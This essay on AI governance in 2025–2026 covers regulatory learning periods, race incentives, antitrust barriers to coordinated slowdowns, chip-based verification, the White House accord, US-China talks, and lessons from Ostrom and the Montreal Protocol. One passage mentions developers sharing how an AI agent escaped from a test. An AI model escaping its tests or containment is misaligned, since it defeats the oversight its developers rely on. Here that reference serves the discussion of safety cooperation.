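Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, worries more about what regulation prevents. Officials have a reason to be too cautious, because people harmed by a bad product are visible and can complain, while nobody can identify the patients a delayed product would have saved. Thierer wants officials to rely on existing law first, and in 2024 he proposed a "learning period" during which governments would hold off on new AI-specific rules. Others, including Senator Ted Cruz in his SANDBOX Act of 2025, would let companies apply for temporary exemptions.

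There is evidence that well-meant rules can harm users, and AI rules written in a hurry could do the same. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the EU's data protection law took effect, and that new apps fell by half. The paper estimates a large loss to users, but it doesn't put a value on the privacy they gained.

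A learning period makes most sense when harms are visible and reversible, since governments can correct them afterwards. Officials will learn little from it unless somebody collects data in the meantime, so Thierer's proposal fits well with monitoring after release. Congress has been reluctant to impose a learning period on the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year block on state AI laws from a budget bill.

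Resilience appeals to both sides because it doesn't require anyone to get permission before releasing a product. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer it to limits on who may build powerful AI, which they think would concentrate the technology in a few companies and make society more fragile. They would put public effort into stronger defences, better technical expertise in government and incident reporting. These measures cost money even if the harm never happens, and governments find it hard to fund them in advance.

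## What could remove the pressure to move faster than is safe?

Even with better-informed regulators and stronger defences, a careful company can lose to a faster one. To remove the pressure to rush, a measure has to make caution worthwhile for all competitors at once. It also has to let each company check that the others comply, because few will hold back for long if they suspect a rival of cheating.

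In the two-developer game, when a disaster only destroys the prize, a developer gains 32 by going fast against a careful rival and 31 against a fast one. A fine of more than 32 would make both careful if inspectors caught every violation. If they caught only a quarter, the fine would have to exceed 128, which is more than the prize of 100. A fine that made only one developer careful would cut its expected payoff from 40 to 9 and raise its rival's to 81, giving the fined developer a strong reason to fight the rule or move abroad.

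Governments and companies have four main routes:

| Route | Whom it binds | Who checks | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding minimum standards | Every company in the jurisdiction | A regulator or auditors | Fines, or removal from the market |
| Agreement between companies | Those that sign | The companies, or evaluators they hire | Usually just the end of the agreement |
| Agreement between states | States that join, and through them their companies | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | Sanctions, or other states withdraw |
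| Charges on harmful conduct | Anyone in the jurisdiction who causes the harm | A tax authority or regulator | The charge, plus penalties for evasion |

Agreements between companies suit the race to build the most capable models, because only a handful of developers take part. Harms from widespread use require standards and charges instead, because the millions of people who, for example, write appeals with a chatbot can't negotiate with one another.

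### Standards and charges

A binding standard holds every competitor to the same requirements, so none loses customers to the others by complying. It can also work quickly if the government already has the power to impose it. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But a national standard can't restrain a foreign company that trains and sells its models elsewhere.

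Charging companies for a harm leaves them free to find the cheapest way to reduce it, but someone has to measure the harm first. A carbon tax works because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, and officials can calculate emissions from fuel sales. Harm from AI has no comparable unit. A tax on computing power would be easy to collect, but a developer would pay as much for a safety test as for a dangerous training run that used the same amount of computing power. A charge for each break-in by an AI agent would be more closely tied to the harm, but it would reward developers that didn't look for break-ins.

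A charge also leaves the total amount of harm uncertain. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman showed that when regulators don't know companies' costs, a fixed limit works better than a charge if damage rises steeply beyond some point. A model that becomes too capable for existing tools to control may be such a case. Charges work better for gradual harms, such as the extra work that bulk filers create for a court.

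### Competition law and the temptation to cheat

Rival AI companies that agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A court could see a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or innovation, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, and existing protections for joint research cover it only in part. Private plaintiffs who win can normally collect three times their losses. In September, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also known as xAI) and Google of illegally agreeing to slow development and claimed this could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)).

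Safety is not an automatic defence under antitrust law. An American engineers' society banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that competitors can't justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Cooperation can also slow safety work. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big car makers of using a joint research agreement to delay pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled.

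AI companies disagree about whether they need an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, saw no need for one to talk about safety. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request for a much broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

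Officials have been sceptical that AI safety work needs special protection from antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves enough room for such work and offered to meet any developer with a concern. A 2014 policy statement already lets companies share technical information about cyber threats, so two developers could probably tell each other how an agent escaped from a test. But Mondaq notes that the statement doesn't settle whether they could coordinate the pace of development or release dates, and only that kind of agreement would relieve the pressure to hurry. The question was still open in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether a joint slowdown needs special protection.

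Even a lawful agreement would be fragile, because each developer could gain by breaking it while its partners stayed careful. The partners could write damages for a breach into a contract, but a court won't enforce a contract that breaks competition law. Legislation avoids both problems, because companies that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with one another.

### How could states check on each other?

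The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows what can happen without verification. It banned biological weapons but did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, ran a huge secret weapons programme for the next two decades.

AI may be easier to inspect, because training the most capable models takes very large numbers of specialised chips. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that these chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and check that the snapshots match the training the developer declared. If 1% of the chips held traces of a hidden training run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of those chips 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

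Shavit's scheme works only if inspectors know where the chips are, so states would also have to track sales and prevent secret stockpiles. As training methods improve, a dangerous model may need fewer chips, which would make its training easier to hide. The scheme would also need further technical work and the consent of governments that distrust each other.

### The appeals, the accord and the dialogue of 2026

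In late July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to a count reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, about 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, as did 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. The letter is good evidence that people inside these companies feel the competitive pressure. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), that pressure makes it too risky for any single developer to slow down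 alone.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. He proposed three steps, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with employee-level access, check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with other states, including China.

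Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models, ETV Bharat reported. President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

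On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page with four commitments: internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or standard test. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), it created no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

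The accord could still matter, because the FTC can sometimes treat a broken public promise as deception, as it has with privacy policies. But the accord doesn't limit speed, so a company can keep all four commitments and move as fast as before.

At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

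Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks includes this (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The next day Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI without saying what they would contain or when they would apply (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). He and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

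| Measure | Whom it binds | Who checks | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Nobody | Nobody | None |
| Amodei's first step | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own promise | Embedded evaluators | A report of the incident, and bad publicity |
| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Company staff, an outside auditor and a board committee | No stated penalty |
| US–China dialogue | Neither state, on any published terms | Nobody | None stated |

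None of the four makes racing less profitable for all the competitors. Amodei seems to accept that promises are not enough. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei presented them as a minimum and opposed a federal law that would broadly override state rules.

### What makes a fishing community keep its rules?

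Some groups solve this kind of problem without a government or a market price. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed pastures, forests and irrigation systems together, in some cases for centuries. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes about 100 fishers at Alanya in Turkey who used to fight over the best spots. They listed the spots, drew lots for them each September and moved along by one spot every day, so that everyone got a turn at the good ones. Cheating was easy to detect because anyone who took another fisher's good spot would meet that fisher there at dawn.

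Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended to share certain features. It was clear who could use the resource and where its boundaries were. Users helped to make the rules, and the people who watched for cheating were users themselves or answered to them. Penalties started small and grew with repeated offences, there were easy ways to settle disputes, and the state let the community run its own affairs. In 2010, Michael Cox and co-authors reviewed 91 later studies and found that they broadly supported her list.

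The leading AI developers meet some of these conditions. They are few, they know one another and they could help to write the rules. But no clear boundary keeps newcomers out, and a developer can't see a rival's training run the way a fisher can see a rival's boat. Embedded evaluators could monitor training runs for all the developers if they answered to all of them, but at present a company can choose and pay its own. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture for this role at $1 billion over five years, which gives Accenture a reason to keep its client happy.

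Small penalties also work less well in a race. A fisher who cheats gains one day's catch, so the others can warn him and carry on, but a developer that cheats might win outright before anyone can respond. Each of Ostrom's cases involved at most about 15,000 people in a single country, so they offer little guidance for rivals on opposite sides of the Pacific.

### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

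The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known successful agreement between states. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Every member of the United Nations had joined by 2009, and countries have phased out nearly 99% of the substances it bans.

The Montreal Protocol changed countries' incentives to cut CFCs. It took effect only when at least 11 countries with two thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so no country had to go first alone. Members stopped buying CFCs from countries that stayed out and resumed if they joined. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, funding to help them do so.

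The problem was also easier than the AI race. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the controls would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $1.3 trillion in benefits even if no other country joined. By that estimate, the United States didn't face a prisoner's dilemma. Violations could also be detected without relying on trust. In 2018 scientists reported, based on air samples, that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there acted.

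| Condition | CFCs | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply | Met for the most advanced models and chips, but not for older capabilities |
| Substitutes | Companies could develop other gases | Existing models may satisfy many customers, but nothing replaces being first |
| A reward for joining | Access to trade, plus money for poorer countries | Missing |
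| Independent detection | Air samples | Satellites can find large data centres but can't see what they compute |
| Agreement on the harm | Strong by the late 1980s | Experts disagree widely |

The missing reward may be the easiest to supply. The US controls exports of advanced chips, but there is no safety agreement that China could join to escape these controls. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Washington tightened the rules on remote access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and that China objected. A treaty modelled on the Montreal Protocol would offer chips in return for verified restraint, but China could then leave the treaty and keep the chips.

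### The case against coordination

Critics suspect that the leading companies want protection from competitors. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the exemption request a ruse. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial racing is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to go public.

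These objections are much stronger against a private pact than against a public law. A legislature can exempt small companies, as Illinois did with its audit duty. A limit on the pace of the most advanced models would restrain the leaders first and give others time to catch up. But a permanent limit would stop newcomers from overtaking the leaders, and detailed safety paperwork costs least for companies with large legal departments. Secrecy adds to the problem. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August smaller developers were already unhappy with the secrecy.

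A slowdown could also let whoever stays outside it take the lead. Amodei proposes restricting China's access to chips and stopping the theft of models, so that American companies can slow down without losing their lead. But if they were nine months ahead, they could delay by at most nine months before a rival caught up. His plan also makes an agreement with China harder to reach. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Alberto, called Amodei's plan an attempt to "curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

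Delaying AI could lead to many preventable deaths. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could eventually prevent a quarter of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 15 million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, that delay would still save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.2 percentage points (15 million out of 8.2 billion).

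Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn so much from today's models. A commenter quoted by thezvi thought a slowdown was pointless until he saw how much AI agents speed up the best safety researchers. A sceptic who puts the risk of extinction below 0.2% would reject a year's delay however well researchers used it. For someone who puts the risk at 5%, the delay would be worthwhile if it removed about a twenty-fifth of that risk, but this reduction depends on companies spending the year on safety.
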